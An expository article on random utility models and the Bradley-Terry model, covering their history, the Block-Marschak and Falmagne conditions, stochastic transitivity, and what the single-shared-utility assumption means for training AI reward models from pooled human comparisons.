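# Random utility models and the assumption of a single latent utility in preference learning

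## What is a random utility model, and where does a single utility enter?

A random utility model is a mathematical account of choices that vary. In the model, the chooser always takes the option with the highest utility, a number representing how much they value it. Choices vary because the utilities are random and follow a probability distribution. Psychologists and economists developed such models between the 1920s and the 1970s, first to study how people compare sensations and later how they choose goods, occupations and ways of travelling. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case that gives each option a single fixed score. Developers of AI language models use it to turn human judgments about which of two responses is better into a numerical reward for training.

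A person may choose differently between the same two options on different days, and two people may choose differently from each other, so it is natural to record choices as frequencies. A *menu* is the set of options on offer in one choice, and a *choice probability* is the probability that a chooser takes a given option from a given menu. For menus of two, p(a,b) is the probability of choosing a over b, so p(b,a) = 1 - p(a,b) when the chooser has to pick one.

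### From lifted weights to econometrics

The first models dealt with inconsistency within one person. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone noted that an observer who repeatedly compares the same two weights or handwriting samples does not always give the same answer. He supposed that each object produces a sensation that fluctuates around a most common value, and that the observer picks the object whose sensation is stronger at that moment. In Case V, the simplest version of the law, the sensations all follow bell curves of the same width, and the share of judgments in favour of one object depends only on the distance between the two objects' most common values.

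Thurstone then extended the law from one observer who judges many times to a group whose members each judge once, and saw that this required a further assumption. For handwriting he thought it safe "if the group is not split in some curious way" by prejudice about particular features. A year later, *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* reported a harder test, in which 239 undergraduates, a deliberately mixed group, went through all 210 pairs of 21 nationalities and races and marked the one in each pair they would rather associate with. A single scale reproduced the observed proportions with an average error of 0.03, compared with an average difference of 0.02 between the proportions for pairs that the students answered twice. The fit was worst for Jews, with an error of 0.06. They made up 15 per cent of the subjects, and Thurstone wrote that prejudice against them was common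 among the others; he suspected that attitudes towards them might have two peaks. One scale can therefore summarise a mixed group's proportions quite well, but this does not show that the students shared a scale. Thurstone himself said that the resulting order described this group and would vary from one group to another.

Another line of work led to the Bradley-Terry formula, which *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. Their work came out of taste testing, where judges tire quickly and find a few samples easier to assess than many (Bradley, 1982, *Paired Comparisons*). In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula, extended to menus of any size, from an axiom about how choices from a small menu relate to choices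 from a larger one.

Block and Marschak (1959) gave the idea its general form, without assuming a bell curve or using scores, in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, a discussion paper published in 1960. According to Hess, Daly and Batley (2018), in *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation*, Marschak's circle wanted to test experimentally whether people conform to it. Daniel McFadden then made it a practical tool for econometrics by splitting utility into a part that the analyst can compute from observable attributes, such as the cost of a journey, and a random remainder. McFadden (2000) recalls in *Economic Choices* that applied economists before the 1960s had usually modelled a market's behaviour as that of one representative agent. His own models replaced that agent with a population of people with differing tastes.

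### The general model as a distribution over rankings

Formally, a random utility model gives the options random utilities U(a), U(b), U(c) and so on, with one fixed joint distribution. The probability of choosing a from a menu M is

P(a, M) = Pr( U(a) > U(b) for every other option b in M ).

In the general model, the joint distribution of utilities must stay the same across menus, and only the set of options being compared changes. The distribution is otherwise unrestricted, so the utilities of two options may be correlated, the distribution may have several peaks, and no option needs a score of its own.

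Since the chooser picks the option with the highest utility, only the order of the utilities matters. If ties have probability zero, each draw of utilities gives a ranking, and three options have six possible rankings. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) treats the three-option case this way, with one decision rule for each ranking and an unknown share of the population following each rule. The probability of choosing an option is then the total share of the rankings that place it above the others on the menu. Conversely, any six shares that add up to one can be turned into a random utility model with the same choice probabilities by giving the options in each ranking utilities of 3, 2 and 1 from top to bottom.

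An invented example with three of the six shares above zero:

| Ranking, best first | Share | Choice from {a,b} | Choice from {b,c} | Choice from {a,c} | Choice from {a,b,c} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.40 | a | b | a | a |
| b, c, a | 0.35 | b | b | c | b |
| c, a, b | 0.25 | a | c | c | c |
| a, c, b | 0 | a | c | a | a |
| b, a, c | 0 | b | b | a | b |
| c, b, a | 0 | b | c | c | c |

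Adding up the shares gives p(a,b) = 0.65, p(b,c) = 0.75 and p(c,a) = 0.60. From the full menu, a is chosen with probability 0.40, b with 0.35 and c with 0.25. The pairwise majorities form a cycle (a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a), even though every ranking in the table is transitive. Some sets of choice frequencies can't be produced by any shares of the six rankings.

### One fixed score per option

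A *Fechnerian model*, after the nineteenth-century psychophysicist Gustav Fechner, gives each option one fixed score u and makes pairwise choice depend on nothing but the difference:

p(a,b) = F( u(a) - u(b) ),

where F is an increasing function with F(0) = 1/2 and F(-d) = 1 - F(d). Bradley calls such models "linear". Thurstone's Case V is the one in which F is the cumulative normal curve. The Bradley-Terry model is the one in which F is logistic:

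p(a,b) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( -(u(a) - u(b)) ) ).

Bradley and Terry wrote the logistic model with positive "worths", as w(a) / (w(a) + w(b)), which is equivalent to the form with scores u when u = log w. Equal scores give even odds, a gap of 1 gives a probability of 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the probabilities, so only differences between scores have meaning. The normal and logistic versions are hard to tell apart in practice; Bradley cites a comparison of the two on judgments of typewriter carbon paper.

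No model of this kind can produce the circle in the example. A p(a,b) above one half requires u(a) > u(b), and the other two majorities require u(b) > u(c) and u(c) > u(a), but no three numbers satisfy all three inequalities.

Bradley-Terry is nonetheless a random utility model, and the link is a particular kind of noise. Let U(a) = u(a) + e(a) and U(b) = u(b) + e(b), where the two noise terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with Pr(e ≤ x) = exp(-exp(-x)). Write d for u(a) - u(b). The chooser takes a whenever e(b) is less than e(a) + d. If e(a) happens to equal x, this has probability exp(-exp(-(x + d))). Averaging over x, weighted by the Gumbel density exp(-x) exp(-exp(-x)), gives

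p(a,b) = ∫ exp(-x) exp( -exp(-x) (1 + exp(-d)) ) dx, with x running over all real numbers.

Now substitute t = exp(-x). The integral becomes

∫ exp( -t (1 + exp(-d)) ) dt, with t running from 0 to infinity,

which equals 1 / (1 + exp(-d)), the Bradley-Terry formula.

On a larger menu each further rival adds one more exponential inside the bracket, and the same steps lead to Luce's formula: the probability of choosing a is exp(u(a)) divided by the sum of exp(u) over everything on the menu. McFadden credits a simple construction of this sort to Anthony Marley, and adds that among independent, identically distributed noise terms only this distribution yields Luce's formula. (He calls it "Weibull", a name that statisticians now give to a different curve.)

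Some AI research uses "random utility model" in a much narrower sense. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven language models compare pairs of jokes, moral dilemmas, cities and isotopes. They apply the name to models with a latent score per item plus independent, identically distributed noise. They state that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if a beats b and b beats c at least half the time, a must beat c at least as often as the larger of those two rates. This is true of their narrow class but not of the general class, as the circular example shows. They reject the narrow class for nearly all their data and instead use a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. That mixture is itself a random utility model in the general sense, since drawing a component and then its noise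 is one way of drawing a utility function. Below, the term always has the general sense.

### Three sources of variation

Labels on a pair of responses could favour a over b 60 per cent of the time, giving p(a,b) = 0.6, for three different reasons. A rater may value a slightly more but sometimes misjudge, as Thurstone's observers did with weights. The rater's tastes may shift, towards brevity on one day and detail on the next, with each label correctly reporting the preference of the moment. Or six raters in ten may always prefer a while the other four always prefer b, and none of them makes mistakes.

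The same ambiguity extends to distributions over rankings. McFadden observes that two models are formally equivalent. In the first, one subject draws a new utility function each time a choice is repeated. In the second, an experimenter draws people at random from a population with differing but fixed utilities and asks each of them once. The second appealed to him because it agrees with the usual economic picture of a rational consumer. Hess and colleagues note that Block and Marschak had in mind one person choosing repeatedly, while McFadden had in mind a population. They add that analysts often cannot separate a chooser's misperception from the analysts' own measurement error.

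The equivalence holds only when each person answers once or the data don't record who answered. If identified raters judge the same pair several times, we can detect a divided population because each rater keeps giving the same answer. Repeated judgments are less useful for distinguishing a mistake from a change of taste.

How the labels should be used depends on the source of the variation. If the variation is error, the 40 per cent who chose b made mistakes, and it makes sense to average them away. But if tastes shift or people differ, those labels accurately record what someone wanted.

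### How a reward model is trained

A reward model is a neural network that gives each response to a prompt a single number, so that a language model can learn to produce responses with high numbers. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes the training data for a reward model. A language model produces two responses, y1 and y2, to a prompt x, and a rater reads both and marks the better one. The data set consists of many triples (x, y1, y2), each labeled with the rater's choice.

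Let r(x,y) be the network's output, and for the i-th comparison let y⁺ be the response that the rater chose and y⁻ the one the rater passed over. Training adjusts the network's parameters so as to minimise the logistic loss, the average over all n comparisons of the negative log-probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the actual label:

L = -(1/n) Σ log s( r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) - r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) ), where s(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(-d)).

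A network that scores both responses equally has a loss of 0.69 on that comparison. The loss is 0.13 if the network scores the chosen response 2 higher than the other and 2.13 if it scores it 2 lower, so confident errors produce the largest losses. If many raters labelled one pair and 60 per cent chose y1, the loss on that pair would be lowest with y1 ahead by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, regardless of which of the three sources had produced the split.

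Such repetition is rare in reward modelling, where a response typically enters one comparison. Sun and colleagues contrast this with public leaderboards, on which people had compared 130 language models more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. The reward-modelling network can score a response, including one it has never seen, only by applying what it has learned from other responses with similar features.

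### The single-latent-utility assumption

The loss contains no symbol for the rater. Reading its minimiser as what the raters value requires the *single-latent-utility assumption*: all pooled labels, meaning comparisons from many raters combined without a record of who made which, are noisy readings of one utility function that every rater shares. In symbols, there is a single function u such that for every rater k, every prompt x and every pair of responses,

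Pr( rater k prefers y1 to y2 ) = Fₖ( u(x,y1) - u(x,y2) ),

where each Fₖ is an increasing function with Fₖ(0) = 1/2. The subscript sits on F and not on u. Raters may differ in how reliably they detect a difference, but they may not differ in which response is better. Bradley-Terry training assumes more, namely that the pooled probabilities follow one logistic curve.

Sun and colleagues state a version of this for reward models. Every response has a fixed true utility, to which each annotator adds a personal bias, and the annotator always picks the response with the higher total. Across annotators, the difference between the biases on any two responses is assumed to follow a standard logistic distribution, as it does if the biases are independent Gumbel draws of equal scale. Annotators can differ under this model, but their differences must behave like random scatter around a common value.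 If a large bloc of annotators dislikes long answers and the rest like them, the difference between the biases on a long and a short answer clusters around two values, and the logistic assumption fails.

The circular example satisfies the general model, since 40, 35 and 25 per cent of raters each follow a consistent ranking, but it visibly breaks the shared-utility assumption. Pooling the raters' choices can also hide a violation. Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper contained such a case, which Bradley retells. Two judges tasted pork roasts from pigs on three diets and compared each pair of diets five times. The first judge chose the diets 1, 7 and 7 times, and the second chose them 7, 5 and 3 times. The pooled counts were 8, 12 and 10, and the test for any difference between the diets gave a chi-square value of 1.07, far below the usual 5 per cent threshold of 5.99. Because the judges' choices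 were recorded separately, Bradley could also test for disagreement between them, which gave 8.50, above the same threshold. The figures are rough, with only fifteen judgments from each judge, but they suggest that the two had opposite tastes, which pooling made look like indifference.

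## When can choice frequencies come from any random utility model?

A population with fixed shares of rankings can produce a majority cycle, but not every pattern of choice. Suppose half of all choosers take a from the menu {a,b}, and 60 per cent take a when c is added. Anyone who ranks a first among the three options also ranks a above b, and only half of the population does that. At most half can therefore choose a from the larger menu, so no random utility model fits these frequencies.

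The same reasoning works for menus of any size and gives a property called *regularity*: adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of choosing one already there. Let D be a menu that contains x, and let E be a larger menu that contains all of D. Every ranking in which x is the best option in E is also a ranking in which x is the best option in D. Adding up the shares of these rankings gives

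P(x, E) ≤ P(x, D).

Saito (2019) gives this proof in *Lecture Note on the Theory of Random Utility Models*. Regularity could fail if adding c changed people's opinion of a, since the shares would then differ between menus.

Regularity is necessary but, as Hess and colleagues point out, not sufficient for a random utility model. The sufficient conditions depend on which menus people have chosen from, and are simplest when the analyst knows the choice probabilities for every possible menu.

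### The Block-Marschak polynomials

For an option x and a menu D that contains it, the *Block-Marschak polynomial* is

K(x, D) = Σ (-1)^|E \ D| P(x, E), summed over all menus E that contain D,

where |E \ D| is the number of options in E that are not in D. The sum starts with x's share of D itself, subtracts its share of each menu with one extra option, adds its share of each menu with two extra options, and continues with alternating signs up to the full set.

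Under a random utility model, this sum, K(x, D), is the probability that x is the best option in D and every option outside D ranks above x. For any ranking in which x is best in D, let E consist of x and everything ranked below it. E is the only menu that contains D, has x as its best option, and leaves out only options ranked above x. Each ranking that contributes to P(x, D) is therefore counted in exactly one K(x, E), so P(x, D) is the sum of K(x, E) over all menus E that contain D. Solving these equations for K, from the full set downwards, produces the alternating signs. Since K(x, D) is then a probability, it cannot be negative.

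With three options, x has four polynomials, which McClellon (2015) writes out in *Non-Additive Random Utility Functions*:

- K(x, {x,y,z}) = P(x, {x,y,z})
- K(x, {x,y}) = p(x,y) - P(x, {x,y,z})
- K(x, {x,z}) = p(x,z) - P(x, {x,y,z})
- K(x, {x}) = 1 - p(x,y) - p(x,z) + P(x, {x,y,z})

The polynomial for the full menu is a choice probability, so it is never negative. For the two pairs that contain x, requiring the polynomial to be non-negative is the same as requiring regularity. The condition for the one-option menu {x} follows from the other conditions, because the probabilities on each menu add up to one. With three options, regularity is therefore sufficient for a random utility model to exist.

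In 1978 Jean-Claude Falmagne proved that, if we know the choice probabilities for every menu, some random utility model generates them if and only if K(x, D) ≥ 0 for every menu D and every option x in D. Salvador Barberá and Prasanta Pattanaik independently proved the same theorem in 1986. Accounts of the earlier history differ slightly. Saito and McClellon credit Block and Marschak with showing that all the inequalities are necessary, whereas *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (Doignon and Saito, 2022) credits them with the case of two-option menus and Falmagne with the extension to the rest.

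### A cycle that passes and a choice pattern that fails

Suppose three equally large groups of raters rank three responses from best to worst. The first group ranks them a, b, c, the second b, c, a, and the third c, a, b. Two of the three groups prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a, so p(a,b) = p(b,c) = p(c,a) = 2/3. Each response takes 1/3 of the choices from the full menu. The polynomials for a, computed from these frequencies alone, are as follows.

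| Polynomial | Calculation | Value | Rankings with this total share |
|---|---|---|---|
| K(a, {a,b,c}) | 1/3 | 1/3 | a first |
| K(a, {a,b}) | 2/3 - 1/3 | 1/3 | c, a, b |
| K(a, {a,c}) | 1/3 - 1/3 | 0 | b, a, c |
| K(a, {a}) | 1 - 2/3 - 1/3 + 1/3 | 1/3 | a last |

Each two-option polynomial gives the share of a single ranking, in which the missing option comes first and x beats the other remaining option. Doing the same for b and c gives K(b, {b,c}) = 1/3, the share of a, b, c, and K(c, {a,c}) = 1/3, the share of b, c, a. The polynomials for the other two rankings are zero. The frequencies therefore determine the three groups exactly, even though the majority preferences form a cycle.

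For the pattern at the start of the section, K(a, {a,b}) is 0.5 - 0.6 = -0.1. In a random utility model, this number would be the share of people who rank c first, a second and b third. A share cannot be negative, so no random utility model fits the pattern. With real data, one also needs a statistical test to tell whether sampling error could explain a negative value.

Four options bring conditions that go beyond regularity. For the menu {a,b}, the requirement is

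P(a, {a,b}) - P(a, {a,b,c}) - P(a, {a,b,d}) + P(a, {a,b,c,d}) ≥ 0.

Suppose a takes 0.5 of the choices from {a,b}, 0.4 when c joins, 0.4 when d joins instead, and 0.2 when both join. Its share never rises as the menu grows, so these figures are regular, but no random utility model can produce them. In such a model, if adding c alone takes 0.1 from a, then 0.1 of the population rank c above a and a above b. Likewise, 0.1 rank d above a and a above b. These groups may overlap, so adding both options can take at most 0.2 from a, but here it takes 0.3. The polynomial equals 0.5 - 0.4 - 0.4 + 0.2 = -0.1. McClellon cites an equivalent interpretation by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer: adding an option must reduce a's share at least as much on a small menu as on a larger one.

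McClellon also shows that regularity alone is enough for choice probabilities to fit a model that gives weights to sets of rankings, where a set's weight never falls as rankings are added to the set. Unlike ordinary shares, the weight of two separate sets together may exceed the sum of their weights. The weights get closer to ordinary shares as the polynomials are non-negative for smaller and smaller menus, and when all the polynomials are non-negative, ordinary shares can reproduce the data.

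### Why non-negative polynomials are enough

Falmagne proved that whenever no polynomial is negative, there are shares of rankings that reproduce the choice frequencies. Samuel Fiorini found a short proof in 2004 that treats the polynomials as amounts flowing through a network.

Consider a diagram with a point for every set of options, from the empty set to the full one, and an arrow from each set to every set formed by adding one option to it. The arrow that adds x to complete the set D carries the amount K(x, D). Because choice probabilities on each menu add up to one, the amount that arrives at any intermediate set equals the amount that leaves it, and exactly one unit leaves the empty set and one unit arrives at the full set. Saito derives the equality at intermediate sets by rearranging the alternating sums, without assuming that the data come from rankings.

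A route through the network adds the options one at a time, so we can read it as a ranking from worst to best. For example, the route from the empty set to {b}, then {a,b}, then {a,b,c} ranks b worst, a second and c best. To divide the whole flow among such routes, we pick any route on which every arrow carries a positive amount. We assign the smallest of these amounts to the corresponding ranking as its share, and subtract it from every arrow on the route. Inflow still equals outflow at every intermediate set, so we can repeat the step. Each round reduces at least one arrow to zero, so the flow is used up after finitely many rounds. The shares add up to one and reproduce every polynomial, and therefore every choice probability.

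In the three-group example, this procedure gives three routes, each with a share of 1/3. With four or more options, the shares need not be unique, because two routes can meet at an intermediate set and swap their remaining parts without changing the amount on any arrow.

With n options, the theorem requires checking n × 2^(n-1) polynomials, as many as there are choice probabilities in the full data. For ten options, that is 5,120 polynomials, compared with 3,628,800 rankings. Kono, Saito and Sandroni (2023) note in *Axiomatization of Random Utility Model with Unobservable Alternatives* that dropping only a few of Falmagne's inequalities leaves a list with no redundancy.

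### When people compare only pairs

Reward-model labels only record choices between two options, so we cannot calculate any of the polynomials when there are three or more options in total. We need other conditions to test whether the choice frequencies could come from a random utility model.

The best known is the *triangle inequality*:

p(a,b) + p(b,c) - p(a,c) ≤ 1.

In a single ranking, each of the three terms is either 1 or 0. The left side could exceed 1 only if a ranked above b, b above c, and a not above c, which is impossible. The average over the population therefore can't exceed 1 either. Hess and colleagues use an equivalent form, in which the sum p(a,b) + p(b,c) + p(c,a) must lie between 1 and 2. The three equal groups produce a circle with three majorities of two-thirds, which add up to exactly 2. No random utility model can produce a circle with three majorities of 70 per cent,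 because those add up to 2.1.

Together with p(a,b) + p(b,a) = 1 and nonnegative probabilities, the triangle inequalities are sufficient for choice frequencies to come from a random utility model if and only if there are at most five options. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) credits this result to Dridi (1980).

Choice probabilities can satisfy every triangle inequality and still not come from any random utility model. In an invented example with six options, a never beats e or f, b never beats d or f, and c never beats d or e. All other comparisons are even, including a against d, b against e and c against f. Suppose someone ranks a above d and b above e. Since a never beats e, this person must also rank e above a, which gives the order b, e, a, d. But that places b above d, which never happens. By the same reasoning, nobody can hold any two of the three preferences a over d, b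 over e and c over f. The three groups who hold them therefore do not overlap, so they cannot each make up half of the population, as the probabilities require.

The inequality that excludes this case is the "3-fence" inequality. In this notation it reads

p(a,d) + p(b,e) + p(c,f) - [p(a,e) + p(a,f) + p(b,d) + p(b,f) + p(c,d) + p(c,e)] ≤ 1.

Here the left side is 1.5. Michael Cohen and Falmagne found the family of fence inequalities in the 1970s, in a manuscript titled as a counterexample to a conjecture of Marschak. Grötschel and colleagues found the same family independently in operations research. An inequality with m pairs needs at least 2m options, so new inequalities in the family appear as the number of options grows. Mathematicians have since described several other families.

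Each ranking of n options can be represented as a point with n(n-1)/2 coordinates, one for each pair of options. Each coordinate is 1 or 0 depending on which option in the pair ranks higher. Mixing rankings in fixed shares means averaging their points, weighted by those shares, and the possible averages form the *linear ordering polytope*. Pairwise probabilities fit some random utility model if and only if they lie in this polytope. Each facet, or flat side, gives an inequality that any complete list must include.

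The number of facets grows very fast. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) reports a lower bound of 488,602,996, which Christof and Reinelt obtained in a 1996 study of small polytopes. Doignon and Saito cite a result by Fishburn and Falmagne that no finite set of simple conditions works for every number of options, and they consider a manageable description unattainable. The obstacle is that finding the best ranking for a table of pairwise scores is NP-hard, so a fast method for all cases would also solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. According to *Random ordering models and flow polytopes*, an efficient description of the pairwise case is therefore infeasible unless that belief is wrong.

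A computer can still check small cases without difficulty. Eight options have 40,320 rankings, and a computer can search for a way to assign shares to those rankings that reproduces the given probabilities, without knowing any of the facets. The hardness results concern how the computation grows with the number of options.

### Other incomplete sets of menus

In the 1970s, McFadden and Marcel Richter found a condition that works for any collection of menus, though they published it only in 1990. It applies to every finite list of observed choices, where each entry consists of an option and the menu from which someone chose it, and entries may repeat. The probabilities of the choices on the list must not add up to more than the largest number of entries that a single ranking can produce. If the choice frequencies meet this condition for every list, some random utility model can produce them.

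The condition is necessary because the sum of the probabilities is the average number of listed choices that a ranking drawn from the population produces, and an average can't exceed the maximum. It is also sufficient because, by a standard theorem on systems of linear inequalities, if no shares of rankings produce the probabilities, some list violates the condition.

Regularity and the triangle inequality are both special cases of this condition. For regularity, the list is "a from {a,b,c}" and "b from {a,b}". No ranking produces both choices, so their probabilities can add up to at most 1. In the failing example, they add up to 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. For the triangle inequality, the list is a over b, b over c and c over a. Any ranking produces at most two of these choices, so their probabilities can add up to at most 2.

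There are infinitely many lists to check, because a list may repeat a choice any number of times. McFadden and Richter proved that some repetition is necessary in general. Kono and colleagues show that letting each choice appear up to twice is enough when the analyst has data from every menu, but not for certain kinds of incomplete data. They also show that many of the resulting inequalities are redundant.

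Their own theorem covers the more specific case where the frequencies of certain options are always missing. A transport analyst might know from ticket revenue how many people take the bus or the train, but not how many walk and how many drive. Suppose the analyst knows the bus and train shares for every combination of available means of transport. The analyst can then calculate the Block-Marschak polynomials for bus and train. All of these must be non-negative, but that no longer guarantees that the shares can come from a random utility model. Anyone who ranks the train above the bus, and the bus above at least one of walking and driving, must also rank the train above both the bus and at least one of walking and driving. The share of people who fit the first description therefore cannot exceed the share who fit the second. Both shares are sums of known polynomials, so the analyst can compare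 them without knowing how many people walk.

In Fiorini's network, this means that an unobserved flow into a group of sets cannot be negative. Kono and colleagues prove that inequalities of this sort, together with the non-negativity of the calculable polynomials, are necessary and sufficient, and that none of them follows from the rest. They warn that merging all unobserved options into one "outside option", as applied economists often do, discards these additional conditions.

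The same reasoning can also narrow down the missing frequencies. Kono and colleagues used data from an experiment in which 141 people chose among five lotteries, and hid the shares of two of the lotteries. The original frequencies were close to a random utility model but did not fit one exactly, so the researchers first replaced them with the nearest frequencies from Luce's formula. The resulting bounds on one hidden lottery's share were much tighter than those that follow only from probabilities summing to one, especially on large menus. Some of the actual shares fell slightly outside the bounds because the original data did not quite fit the model.

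*Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (Chang, Saito and Zhu, 2026) handles an arbitrary set of menus by treating the choice probabilities for unobserved menus as unknowns. By Falmagne's theorem, the observed frequencies fit a random utility model if and only if some values for the unknowns make every Block-Marschak polynomial non-negative. This replaces a search over n! rankings with a problem in n × 2^(n-1) variables, about 419 million for 25 options. The variables have a regular structure that suits graphics processors. On one data set with 25 options, the method cut the time for a statistical test from 57 hours to about 25 minutes. The general problem remains NP-hard, and computer memory limits how many options the method can handle. Chang, Saito and Zhu also applied the method to choices by two language models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and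 GPT-6 Luna, and rejected the random utility model for both.

### Frequencies that fit although nobody maximises anything

Choice frequencies may satisfy all of these conditions even if the people choosing don't have consistent rankings. Caliari and Petri (2024), in *Irrational Random Utility Models*, illustrate this with a menu of chicken, steak and frogs' legs. Suppose half the diners rank them in that order, and the other half prefer steak to chicken and chicken to frogs' legs. Chicken and steak then each get half the orders, whether or not frogs' legs are available, and no one orders frogs' legs when they could have either of the other dishes.

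A very different population produces the same frequencies. Half of its members choose chicken over steak but switch to steak when frogs' legs are added to the menu. The other half switch from steak to chicken. No individual follows a ranking, but the switches cancel out.

The cancellation in this example depends on an even split. If 51 per cent of orders are for chicken and 49 per cent for steak on both menus, at least 2 per cent of the diners must follow the ranking chicken, steak, frogs' legs. Anyone who orders chicken from the full menu without following that ranking must order steak from the menu of chicken and steak, and only 49 per cent of diners do that. More generally, Caliari and Petri prove that a population with no consistent individuals can imitate a random utility model if and only if the rankings in the model are sufficiently uncorrelated. If only some positive fraction of the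 population must be inconsistent, almost every random utility model can be imitated, including every model in which all rankings have a positive share.

The same thing can happen with pairwise labels. Suppose half the raters prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, and the other half have the reverse preferences. Every rater's preferences are cyclic, but each pooled probability is exactly one half. A random utility model with equal shares of all six rankings fits these probabilities perfectly, and so does a Bradley-Terry model that gives a, b and c the same score.

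## What more must hold for Bradley-Terry?

A Bradley-Terry model must meet every condition that applies to a random utility model, plus several more that relate the choice probabilities of different pairs. The weakest of these extra conditions only rules out majority cycles, while the strongest determines p(a,c) exactly from p(a,b) and p(b,c).

### From weak to strong stochastic transitivity

Suppose choosers take a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time. *Stochastic transitivity* requires that they also take a over c often enough, and it comes in three strengths:

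- weak: p(a,c) is at least 1/2
- moderate: p(a,c) is at least the smaller of p(a,b) and p(b,c)
- strong: p(a,c) is at least the larger of p(a,b) and p(b,c)

Weak stochastic transitivity rules out majority cycles, so we can rank a finite set of options by majority preference and assign them numbers with u(a) ≥ u(b) exactly when p(a,b) ≥ 1/2. Only the order of these numbers is meaningful, because the condition treats probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 the same. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) lists this among the reasons to stop using the condition to test whether a person's preferences are transitive. A more serious reason is that someone whose ranking varies from day to day can produce a majority cycle without ever holding a cyclic preference.

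Weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality do not imply each other. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) point this out in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* before applying both to language models' choices between gambles. The three equal groups of raters whose majorities form a cycle satisfy the triangle inequality but violate weak transitivity. Here p(a,b) and p(b,c) are 2/3 and p(a,c) is 1/3, so p(a,b) + p(b,c) - p(a,c) is exactly 1, the most the triangle inequality allows.

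For the other direction, let p(a,b) = p(b,c) = 0.9 and p(a,c) = 0.6. All three majorities agree with the order a, b, c, so weak transitivity holds. But p(a,b) + p(b,c) - p(a,c) = 1.2, and the triangle inequality requires this to be at most 1, so no random utility model fits.

Moderate transitivity does imply the triangle inequality. If p(a,c) is at least the smaller of the other two probabilities, then p(a,b) + p(b,c) - p(a,c) is at most the larger of them, and so at most 1. It also has a natural model behind it. He and Natenzon (2024), in *Moderate Utility*, study models in which the choice probability increases with

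( u(a) - u(b) ) / d(a,b),

where d(a,b) measures how different the two options are. The measure must behave like a distance, so the direct route from a to c is never longer than the route through b. It follows that the ratio for a and c is at least

[ ( u(a) - u(b) ) + ( u(b) - u(c) ) ] / [ d(a,b) + d(b,c) ],

and this fraction lies between the ratio for a and b and the ratio for b and c. The probability p(a,c) can therefore never fall below the smaller of the other two, and can equal it only if all three are equal. He and Natenzon prove the converse as well: any choice probabilities with this property fit such a model.

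To see what the distance adds, suppose b and c are quite different essays, and a is a copy of b with one spelling mistake corrected. Raters can easily tell that a is better than b, but find it hard to compare either with c. Suppose the utility gap is 0.3 between a and b, at a distance of 0.1, and 4 between b and c, at a distance of 10. The distance from a to c is also 10. Dividing each gap by its distance gives 3 for a and b, 0.4 for b and c, and 0.43 for a and c. The logistic curve converts these ratios to p(a,b) = 0.95, p(b,c) = 0.60 and p(a,c) = 0.61. Moderate transitivity holds, but strong transitivity fails because it would require p(a,c) to be at least 0.95.

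Strong transitivity rules out this effect of similarity. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, show that it is equivalent to requiring that if a beats b at least half the time, then a does at least as well as b against every other option. The essay example violates this condition because b beats c, yet b wins only 5 per cent of its comparisons with a, while c wins 39 per cent. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) connects strong transitivity with "simple scalability", under which each option has one position on a scale and choice probabilities depend only on these positions.

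The difference also affects how accurately the pairwise probabilities can be estimated. Under strong transitivity, the average error of the best estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of options n grows. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that under moderate or weak transitivity the worst-case error stays above a fixed constant, so these conditions alone don't guarantee an accurate estimate, even when n is large.

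### The quadruple condition

A Fechnerian model needs more than positions on a scale, because the size of the gap between two scores must determine the choice probability. If p(a,b) ≥ p(c,d), then u(a) - u(b) ≥ u(c) - u(d). Moving u(b) and u(c) to the other sides gives u(a) - u(c) ≥ u(b) - u(d), and therefore p(a,c) ≥ p(b,d). The same steps work in reverse. This yields the *quadruple condition*:

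p(a,b) ≥ p(c,d) exactly when p(a,c) ≥ p(b,d).

The quadruple condition implies strong transitivity. By convention p(c,c) = 1/2, so if p(a,b) ≥ 1/2, then p(a,b) ≥ p(c,c). The quadruple condition then gives p(a,c) ≥ p(b,c), which is Davidson and Marschak's version of strong transitivity.

The reverse does not hold. Consider four options with these probabilities:

- p(a,b) = 0.70, p(b,c) = 0.60, p(c,d) = 0.60
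- p(a,c) = 0.75, p(b,d) = 0.80, p(a,d) = 0.90

These probabilities satisfy strong transitivity, but no scores fit them. The gap between a and b would have to be larger than the gap between c and d. Adding the gap between b and c to both would then make the gap between a and c larger than the gap between b and d. But the probability of choosing a over c is 0.75, which is smaller than the 0.80 probability of choosing b over d, so the gap between a and c would also have to be the smaller one.

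The quadruple condition is enough for scores to exist only for some sets of options. Davidson and Marschak proved that it is enough when the options vary continuously, as did Gérard Debreu in the same year. Debreu's version requires, among other things, that whenever b beats a with probability above q and c beats a with probability below q, some option beats a with probability exactly q. This requirement is plausible for bets whose stakes can take almost any value.

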